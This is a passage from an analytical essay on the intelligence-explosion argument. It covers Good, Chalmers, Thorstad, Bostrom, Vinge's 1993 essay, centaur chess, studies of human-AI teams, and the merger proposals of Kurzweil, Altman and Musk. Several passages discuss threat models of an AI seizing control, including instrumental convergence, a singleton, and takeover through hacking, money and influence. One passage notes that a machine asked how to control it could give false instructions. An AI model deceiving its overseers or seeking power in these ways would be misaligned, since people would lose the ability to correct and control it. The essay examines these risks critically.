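The comparison makes it less likely that intelligence suddenly becomes very hard to improve at the human level. But evolution worked blindly on animals no cleverer than humans, so its record does not show how hard it would be for an engineer to go further. Yudkowsky calls his version of the history "incredibly oversimplified" and says nobody understands intelligence well enough to calculate the returns.

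Thorstad also thinks that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs extraordinary evidence. Estimates of r are the right kind of evidence, but the current ones are too close to one and too uncertain to meet his standard. They are also too high to justify dismissing the idea.

### Bottlenecks and limits

Thorstad argues that a single persistent bottleneck would be enough to slow AI self-improvement. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. He points out that building factories and mining materials would still take time even if machines did all the thinking.

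How much the remaining human work slows an intelligence explosion depends on whether its share shrinks. With 99 percent of the work automated, the limit is a hundredfold speed-up, and with 99.9 percent it is a thousandfold. In Tadepalli's model some human tasks always remain, but an explosion can still happen if their share falls fast enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion for the wider economy. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. These results come from models, however, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate.

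Computing power is a more troublesome bottleneck, because researchers need it to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far more thinking can replace experiments. An explosion looks possible if the substitution is easy. Otherwise, with a fixed supply of chips, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Progress could then run away even with a constant number of human researchers, which the paper describes as implausible.

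Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this question mixed. The answer depends partly on whether small, cheap experiments can show what will work in the largest systems. Tadepalli's 49 percent figure leaves out this bottleneck, so the chance of an explosion may be lower.

The time between generations also matters. Yudkowsky describes the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If a few of the neutrons had not come out with a delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, one such delay is training a new model, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can shorten the delay by improving an existing model, but nobody knows how far that can go.

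Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes a less dramatic outcome, in which AI models become central to research but friction reduces the gains. As developers add more computing power and AI agents, more of the work is repetition, which corresponds to a low λ in the growth equation. The essay still predicts socially destabilising changes within a few years, but from progress that looks more linear than exponential.

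Physical laws also set a limit to intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought humans close to that limit, whereas Walsh sees no particular reason to believe that it lies far above us. Walsh adds, correctly, that some problems are beyond any computer, however fast. But people cannot solve those problems either, so a machine could fail at all of them and still be far superior to us.

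### What "intelligence" measures

The argument assumes that intelligence is a quantity that can grow. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Chalmers admits that changing the scale can make his argument fail. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Chalmers, in a talk, refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but by comparison with average humans, the most intelligent human and a mouse, which assumes that intelligence can be measured on one scale.

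Thorstad notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers in 2022 would have been about 33 million times as intelligent as those in 1972. He finds this implausible and argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power led only to steady gains at chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

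Walsh's problem with scales applies to the chess evidence. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither the rating nor the odds is the single correct measure of a chess program's intelligence.

Chalmers avoids this problem by making the argument without the word "intelligence". He needs only some ability, such as programming skill, that lets a system create other systems with more of the same ability. If that ability grows explosively, any other abilities that depend on it will grow too.

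This also answers what Walsh considers one of his strongest objections, that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. Walsh pointed out in 2016 that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech without helping anyone to improve deep learning. Chalmers can reply that the ability that matters is the ability to improve AI. Walsh's example is also dated, since AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to Chan and colleagues.

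Walsh also argues that speed is no substitute for intelligence, because a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. But Chalmers's first premise already assumes a system of human ability, and speeding up a competent researcher is much more useful than speeding up a dog. Walsh asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point, when it is only one point on a spectrum that includes cockroaches and mice. The human level matters mainly because humans do AI research now, so machines could take it over somewhere around that level.

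If the argument drops "intelligence", the explosion may be limited to some abilities. A system that becomes brilliant at improving AI may not become brilliant at medicine, war or persuasion. Chalmers calls the connection between such abilities an open question and finds it easier to believe for science than for happiness. Cunningham and colleagues allow in their models for AI that improves at its own research without improving much at other valuable work. In a note published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of them add that people use very different definitions of recursive self-improvement. The growth estimates described above measure progress in AI research, so they cannot show whether the resulting system would exceed humans at nearly everything.

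### From an explosion to extinction

Even if every step of Good's argument holds, it does not follow that humans will die out. A blog post by Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) separates the "Explosion thesis" from the "Unfriendliness thesis". Good himself wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an explosion could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

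Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds the premises that turn the explosion into a threat. Thorstad sets them out as follows:

- **Speed.** Bostrom thinks it most likely that AI will go from human level to superintelligence within minutes to years. One project could then get so far ahead that nobody could catch up, and its AI could become a "singleton", a single agent that makes the decisions for the whole world.
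- **Goals that need not be humane.** If the orthogonality thesis is right, great intelligence would not guarantee that a machine cared about people.
- **The usefulness of power.** Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, energy and computing power, and harder to reach after being switched off. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*. A machine with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore still have a reason to take control.

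Together these premises describe a machine that can overpower humanity and may have a reason to do so. If AI develops slowly, rivals and governments have time to respond. If great intelligence leads to kindness, a machine with absolute power may be safe. If power is not useful for most goals, a machine with strange goals might leave people alone.

But even all three premises make extinction likely only with a fourth, that the builders will fail to give the machine suitable goals or to keep it under control. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have terrible goals, but it could also sincerely want to serve people. Even Yudkowsky writes that a very fast explosion is neither necessarily bad nor inevitably good, and that the outcome depends on the AI's goals.

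Even a singleton is not dangerous by definition. In 1962 Good wanted the world eventually to have only one ultraintelligent machine, controlled by the United Nations, because he worried that several would come into conflict. Bostrom fears that the machine itself would be in control.

Thorstad thinks that doubts about the intelligence explosion are an underrated answer to Bostrom. Without an explosion, people who warn about AI have to explain how a slower and weaker machine could gain control before anyone stopped it, and how it could then destroy humanity. They also have to show why the present generation should act when a later one would know more. Some writers have taken up this challenge, including Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report replaced Bostrom's overwhelming "cognitive superpowers" with more ordinary means, such as hacking, money and social influence. AI could therefore still be dangerous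 even if Good's argument fails completely, but the case for danger would need more support at each of these points.

Good's safeguard was the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Chalmers, Walsh and Yudkowsky all leave this out when they quote him, and Gizmodo complains that people almost always omit it. The proviso makes human control depend on the machine's own instructions. A docile machine would give honest instructions, but one with other plans could give false ones, and people much less intelligent than it might not be able to tell the difference.

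## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay: extinction and composite human-machine minds

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a short piece for the magazine Omni in January 1983 as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Ten years later he gave a much fuller account, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards.

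I. J. Good had written about a machine that designs better machines. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in four ways:

1. Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network "wakes up" together with its users as one superhuman entity.
3. The interface between people and computers becomes so close that the users can reasonably count as superhuman.
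4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The network and the close interface would both be composite intelligences, because people are working parts of them.

Whatever the route, Vinge expected a runaway like the one Good described, and he explained it by comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests an invention by whether the animals that have it survive. Humans can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster, and a superhuman mind would be faster still. He thought von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, such progress would lead to "a glut of technical riches".

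### The forecast

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which can at best be used to predict when enough computing power will exist. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he cites expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge also thought the software would take longer, so self-aware machines would have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. On those assumptions, a date after 2030 would not be very surprising, at least for the first route.

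Vinge treated the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but four routes that depend on the same trend justify much less confidence than four independent ones. He said himself that the first three depend on better hardware, and in a note to a later edition he added that the biological one does too, indirectly.

Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction failed. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing that gap would take about fifty years. In that case, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off long before then, in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex design work. Very powerful computers would exist, but nothing would ever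 wake up. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling until at least 2014, so this sign of failure did not appear when he said it would. His thirty-year deadline passed in 2023, but his looser deadline of 2030 has not yet passed.

### Extinction and the claim that nobody can prevent it

Vinge thought that Good had correctly described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had avoided its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed using superhuman machines safely by confining them or giving them rules. Vinge believed that neither method would both keep the machines under control and survive competition from less restricted ones.

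Vinge gives human extinction only one sentence, calling it "one possibility". He describes no mechanism and supports the claim only with the comparison between humans and animals. Bostrom later added premises about a machine's goals and the usefulness of power. The comparison makes it plausible that humans would be at the mercy of something stronger, but it doesn't show how they would be treated, since people treat pets, whales and rats very differently.

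Vinge suggested that extinction might not be the scariest outcome. A posthuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as parts of devices or of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very similar to humans, except for a devotion to one task that would put a person in a mental hospital today. These creatures might be the closest thing left to humanity.

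Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, people will not be able to prevent it. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if all the world's governments were in "deadly fear" of the result. The cadets and staff at West Point later gave Chalmers much the same reason.

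This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but it is weaker against a ban that rivals agree on, and the fear matters more than Vinge allowed. Suppose two countries can each either race to build a superhuman machine or hold back. Each values the present situation at 1, winning the race at 2, losing it at 0.5, and the death of everyone at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The figures below are one country's average results.

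| Chance that the machine kills everyone | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back: 1.0; race: 1.8 | Hold back: 0.45; race: 1.13 |
| 60% | Hold back: 1.0; race: 0.8 | Hold back: 0.2; race: 0.5 |

At a risk of 10 percent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as Vinge assumed. At 60 percent, racing is better only if the rival races too, and both countries would prefer a ban that each could trust the other to keep. With these values, the change comes at 50 percent. The numbers are arbitrary, but as long as the prize is finite, some level of danger makes mutual restraint the better choice. The difficulty is then trust and inspection, which Vinge does not discuss.

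Vinge's better point is that competition rewards every advance. Each step is useful and none looks like the deadly one, so governments may not become afraid until very late. This is a serious obstacle to a ban, but it is far from proof that a ban is impossible. Countries' record of restraint with dangerous weapons is mixed. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning them, but most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not done so.

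Vinge qualified his claim that the singularity is inevitable. He wrote that small things can trigger an avalanche, and that people are still free to choose the initial conditions, even if they can't tell which choice is right. The option he discussed at most length was intelligence amplification.

### Minds made of people and machines

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was already under way, though its developers mostly didn't recognise it. He argued that every improvement in people's ability to find or share information is, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. He wanted researchers to treat work on networks and interfaces as something as profound, and potentially as wild, as AI.

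One of Vinge's proposals was to use local computer networks to make human teams more effective than their individual members. He suggested regarding the group's activity as a "combination organism". Its designers would need something like rules of order for meetings, to keep the group focused and to separate each member's expertise from their ego. Vinge meant this for project teams and not for politics, where he thought the automation would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

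The internet was the same idea on a much larger scale, with millions of people as its intelligent components. Vinge's evidence was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He thought computer systems were already so complex that they would break down without the help their administrators got from the Usenet "group mind". He wrote that this project was advancing faster than any of his others and might bring about the singularity before anything else. A slightly changed text of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), omits that remark.

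Vinge used "composite systems" for a closer combination, in which machines rely on living things for guidance or for abilities that engineers don't yet understand well enough to build. He started with artificial limbs connected to nerves, then moved to direct links to the brain, where even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose from menus. A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would require a vast web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding such a channel to the brain's existing ones would be harder still, so Vinge suggested placing the electrodes while the brain was forming, and trying this first in animal embryos.

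It is hard to tell when these combinations would count as superhuman. Vinge wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. If that counts as superhuman, the singularity had already happened by 1993. A stricter standard would require the combination to do better than either the people or the machines alone, and its gains to help produce still better combinations. Researchers can test the first requirement, and have done so with chess and many other tasks.

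### Why Vinge gave up the hope of safety

Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in the change. After reviewing his proposals, he was sure only that they deserved consideration and might provide more options.

One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". He wrote that even an internet that woke up along with all of humanity could be a nightmare, citing Michael Swanwick's science-fiction novel *Vacuum Flowers*.

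An amplified elite would be much less dangerous if amplification were as cheap as a phone, and much more dangerous if the first people to be amplified could stop others from following. The argument about aggression is less convincing because evolution also gave humans affection, fairness and loyalty. Vinge cites the biologist Lynn Margulis for the view that cooperation between organisms drives evolution. A mind built from scratch could lack both human aggression and any concern for people. So a human part doesn't make a composite mind safe, but it doesn't clearly make it more dangerous either.

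Vinge's last worry applied even to a good future, in which humans became their own successors, treated unaltered people kindly, and lived as long as the universe allowed. He argued that a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so an immortal mind would have to keep growing. Eventually it might have little fellow-feeling with the person it used to be.

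Fast communication would blur the boundaries between people too. Speech and writing carry little information per second, which helps keep minds separate. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information much faster and to copy and merge parts of themselves. If two people merged and the resulting mind broke a promise one of them had made, it is unclear whether anyone would be left to blame, or whether the mind that made the promise would still exist. Vinge thought that ordinary ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds, and that the new era would be too different to fit them.

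All of this could happen with everyone's consent, and Vinge did not reject it. He believed knowledge, memory and thought could survive, and he ended the essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond our comprehension.

### What happened to the chess teams

Vinge suggested in 1993 that chess tournaments should admit teams of humans and computers. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he wanted to know whether a person could use that power to get something even better. The former world champion Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, had the same hope. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes the aim as combining human and machine to play the highest level of chess ever.

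In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which players could use any help they liked. Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes Kasparov's account, in which the prize money attracted groups of grandmasters with several computers each. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes Kasparov's conclusion that weak players with a good process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with a worse process.

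One tournament is weak evidence for such a famous rule. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 with almost as many by computers playing alone, using a chess program from 2013 to judge the moves. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often they matched the program's choices, but slightly fewer than half of the top places when he ranked them by average error. This suggests that the teams found the best move more often than the computers did, but made worse mistakes when they missed it.

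Human help still seemed to be useful in 2014. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reports on a tournament with 30 players, most of them "centaurs", the usual name for human-computer teams. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led programs playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. Their lead doesn't depend on having had the white pieces somewhat more often, but it was small enough that luck could have produced much of it.

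Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who directed the tournament, explains that the humans prepared openings, managed the clock, compared programs that disagreed, and chose between moves that a program rated equally. They also lost time and made operating mistakes. In one game a player missed a winning queen move because he trusted his programs, which rated it a draw. His opponent, watching a different program, noticed the move's strength during the three and a half minutes the player spent thinking. In a later test, one leading program took 80 minutes to show any advantage in the move.

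Correspondence chess is a longer-running test, since players have plenty of time for each move and the rules permit computers. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he beat the Russian correspondence champion in a 2017 event with an opening move that was "human inspired and computer confirmed". He says that neural-network programs then changed everything. In 1996 he had won a North American tournament with nine more wins than losses. A margin of two was enough for the world title, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In August 2026, Tani reported to the correspondence chess federation that 54 percent of the games in the 34th world final had finished, all as draws (*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2026).

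Even the choice between programs is now made by a program, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). In a later book, quoted in Collins's *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking*, Kasparov describes the history of humans against machines as "a few years of struggle for supremacy. Then, game over." Human-machine teams lasted longer than that, but the measurements showing an advantage from having a human come from a period of about ten years.

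The draws don't quite prove that humans now add nothing, because if perfect play leads to a draw, two nearly perfect sides will draw whether or not a person is helping. Chess may be too small a game to show any further improvement, while scientific research has no obvious limit of this kind. Still, Vinge himself proposed chess, and people lost most of their role in it because the programs got better, without any change in the rules.

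### Experiments on other tasks

The best evidence from outside chess is a statistical summary of earlier experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone, and the two together, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

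| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of human or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when humans were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
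| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better. The gain on creative tasks is uncertain because only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

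The two most instructive results come from one research team, which used the same set-up for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the combination 69 percent. On pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the combination 90 percent. If the errors of people and AI were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 88 percent of the reviews and 95 percent of the birds. Combining them could therefore improve accuracy a lot on both tasks, but only if people knew when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why the combination beat both people and the AI on birds but did worse than the AI alone on reviews.

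That is bad news for composite intelligence if AI keeps improving, because more tasks will resemble the fake reviews. But in more than 95 percent of the systems, a person received advice from the AI and made the final decision. Vinge complained in 1993 that such systems were too much like oracles, and asked for designs in which people also guide the program. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, which is far too uncertain to rely on. The summary also excludes any task that people or AI could not do alone, where a combination may help most.

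A later analysis suggests that the experiments were also unfair to people because they gave them little chance to discover when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases without practice.

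In the August 2026 version, the average effect relative to the better of human or AI is 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference is larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 when there was feedback, again uncertain, and a clear loss of 0.31 when there was none. People may find an explanation persuasive whether or not the answer is right, and may need feedback to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, none of the studies varied feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

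Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that recorded each decision. Where participants had useful signals, they gradually learned to agree with the AI when it was better than they were. This would reduce the losses, but someone who defers to a stronger AI can at best equal it. To surpass it, people have to recognise the cases in which they know better, and enough of those cases have to remain.

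### Is amplification the easier road?

Vinge thought it "very likely" that amplifying human intelligence would be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, so extending humans should be easier than working out what they are and then building a machine to match.

Vinge was right that amplification would come easily, if it means making people better at their work, as the +0.64 in the table shows. But his reason for thinking AI would be harder turned out to be wrong, because engineers did not need to understand the human mind. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and random moves, and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours by playing against itself. There is no comparable method for improving the human half of a human-machine team.

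A composite mind also has the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad describes, because its human part works at the usual human pace. A higher-bandwidth connection to the brain would save people the time they spend reading and typing, but they would still have to think. Competition, which Vinge believed no law could stop, would then favour teams that gave their human members less and less to do. The alternative is to speed up and copy the human part as well, but Vinge doubted that the resulting minds would feel much for the people they had once been.

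## Merging with machines in order to survive: Kurzweil, Musk and Altman

The inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known timetable for merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that AI would reach the human level by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), whose subtitle is *When We Merge with AI*. Vinge counted combinations of people and machines among several routes to the singularity, whereas Kurzweil thinks the singularity will mainly consist of people merging with machines. He expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect it to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and the machine part of a person's thinking to far exceed the biological part by 2045.

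### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases these dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Better technology gives people better tools for making the next technology, so the power of information technology grows exponentially, and its doubling time gradually shrinks. When one kind of hardware nears its limits, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. His main evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money has bought since about 1900.

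Kurzweil arrived at the year 2045 by arithmetic. He estimates that a brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10^26. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars, roughly what he thought the world would then spend on computers each year, would buy 10^35, or a billion times the power of all human brains. He chose 2045 because the machines' lead seemed overwhelming by that point, but the curve is smooth and nothing on it becomes infinite, unlike the population in the 1960 equation.

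The law can be tested because it predicts how much computing a dollar should buy in a given year. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the power of one brain, 10^16 calculations per second, around 2020. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $700 graphics card released that year, performs about 3 × 10^13 standard calculations per second, less than 1/200 of the computing per dollar that he expected. AI programs can use less precise arithmetic, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The forecast also requires a ten-billion-fold improvement between 2020 and 2045, or one doubling every nine months. At one doubling every two years, the historical pace for transistors on a chip, that improvement would take 66 years.

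The forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up better than the hardware forecast behind it. AI companies built computers costing billions instead of waiting for a $1,000 computer to match the human brain. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher and historian Torres (2026) reports that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all expect superintelligence within five years. They have an interest in saying so, but few people in their position would have said it in 2005.

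Kurzweil's critics have paid most attention to another chart, "Countdown to Singularity", which plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that runs towards the present. Kurzweil used fifteen lists of milestones, most of them compiled by other people, to avoid the charge that he had chosen the milestones himself.

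That does not remove the problem, because everyone remembers the recent past in more detail. Suppose a historian lists events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so each gap is nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, and the points form a perfectly straight line. A Roman historian with the same habit would have drawn the same line, ending in Roman times. The biologist PZ Myers also objected that the chart treats the evolution of whole groups of animals and the invention of single devices as the same kind of event. The price of computing is much better evidence, because nobody has to decide what counts as a milestone.

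Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in 2011. They argued that laws of this kind can stop holding, and that brain research faces a "complexity brake" because each discovery reveals how much more there is to understand. Kurzweil replied that physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas even though they cannot predict the path of any one molecule. But a gas has no equivalent of researchers running out of easy discoveries.

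The complexity brake is a stronger objection to merger than to human-level AI. A company can train an AI without knowing how neurons represent a thought, but a machine that adds to someone's thoughts has to work with that person's neurons.

Kurzweil now also advises Subsense, a company that is trying to build such a connection. According to International Business Times Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*, Subsense wants users to inhale nanoparticles that a magnetic headset would control inside the brain. The headset shown at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. "Ultimately, we want to merge the smartphone with the brain," Kurzweil said there.

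### Altman's argument from conflict

Kurzweil usually presents merger as a promise of longer lives and wider minds, but he has also warned that anyone who refuses to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Sam Altman made this kind of warning the centre of his case. Altman, in *The Merge*, an essay from 2017, argues roughly as follows:

1. People will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first.
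2. If two species both want to be the dominant one, they will come into conflict.
3. A merger would put humans and AI on one team, whose members care about each other.
4. A merger is therefore probably humanity's "best-case scenario".

The alternative to merging, according to Altman, is that humans become the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and is then no longer needed. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* reports that Elon Musk has used the same image.

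The second step assumes that AI will want to dominate. Bostrom's point that power is useful gives a reason to fear this, but a machine that sincerely wanted to serve people would not be a rival. Altman does not discuss whether anyone could build such a machine, although doing so would remove the conflict without a merger.

The third step is weaker still, because belonging to one species has not stopped humans from fighting wars. Altman also defines a merger so broadly that it includes becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Such a friendship would give the chatbot no reason to care about the person, even if the person came to care about the chatbot.

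Altman's evidence that the merger has already begun also counts against his conclusion. He writes that phones control people, that social media feeds determine how they feel, and that he became "extremely addicted to the internet" before he made an effort to resist. If these are examples of a merger, the machines control the people in it. The essay ends by asking for worldwide coordination, though it also says that technical progress probably cannot be stopped. If governments could coordinate a merger between humans and machines, they might also be able to coordinate a slowdown in technical progress.

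Hyperdimensional's *I love those who do not know how to live*, which quotes Altman with approval, gives a reason for merging that does not depend on rivalry. It argues that people may need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their collective grasp on the world. Losing that grasp would be a problem even if AI is friendly, because people who cannot follow what their machines are doing cannot easily correct them. Whether fusion would help depends on whether the human or the machine part of the fused mind understands what is happening.

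### Musk's argument from speed

Musk founded Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, in 2016. He is bothered by what he calls the "bandwidth problem", according to Scientific American: people can think and feel far more than they can say or write in the same time. Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023) describes his claim that electrodes will hugely increase the rate at which data flows into and out of the brain. Musk's argument for Neuralink has five steps:

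1. AI will become far more intelligent than people are without help.
2. People can take in a lot of information quickly, but their speech and fingers let it out slowly.
3. This slow output keeps them from working with a much faster AI as equals, or from directing it.
4. Brain implants can make human output many times faster.
5. People should therefore develop implants, so that they can keep up with AI.

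The size of the gap in communication speed is already a difficulty for Musk's argument. *Living Together* (2017) puts the fastest human communication at about 60 bits per second and a modern computer's at gigabits per second, around a hundred million times faster. (One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.) An implant that made people a thousand times faster would still leave the computer a hundred thousand times ahead. Matching the computer's speed is hopeless, so the argument needs a human speed that would be good enough, and Musk has not said what it is.

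### How fast the implants are

Researchers can measure the fourth step directly. The table compares the best published speeds of implants with ordinary speech and typing. The last column assumes five characters per word and one bit per character, roughly the information in English text when the reader can use context to guess what comes next.

| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
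|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Speech implant, record speed, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 |
| Speech implant, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 | 5 |
| Speech implant, average over nearly two years at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink, typing with ten imagined fingers | up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3 |
| Typing implant with a standard keyboard layout | 22 | 1.8 |

*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a systematic review, gives the speeds for conversation and phone typing, and the first two for implants. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports Neuralink's own published figure. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes the slowest device, which two people with paralysis used to type by attempting to move their fingers.

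The home user has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that he used his implant for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and communicated almost two million words. He rated 92 percent of his sentences as at least mostly correct, and he kept a full-time job. This is a large gain for someone who can barely speak, but a healthy person would lose about two-thirds of their speed by switching from speech to the same device.

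Estimates in bits depend on how much context the researchers count. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives about 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages, three times the figure in the table. The rate hardly varies between languages because those spoken faster carry less information per syllable. By that measure the implants would also be faster, but still slower than speech.

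Musk could reply that the technology is young. Before 2020, users of implants mostly picked letters on a screen with a cursor, and the records in the table came within a few years of the switch to decoding speech. But Neuralink's target of 140 words a minute, reported in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), is still slower than conversation. Today's speech implants read the brain's instructions to the mouth and tongue while a person tries to talk, so the speed of talking limits them. A much faster device would have to read something other than attempted speech.

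Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a much higher rate, more than 200 bits per second, on a benchmark that the company designed. The researchers played sounds to sheep and identified the sounds from the animals' brain activity. This test measures how much information the electrodes can pick up, which matters for engineering, but it does not measure intentional communication.

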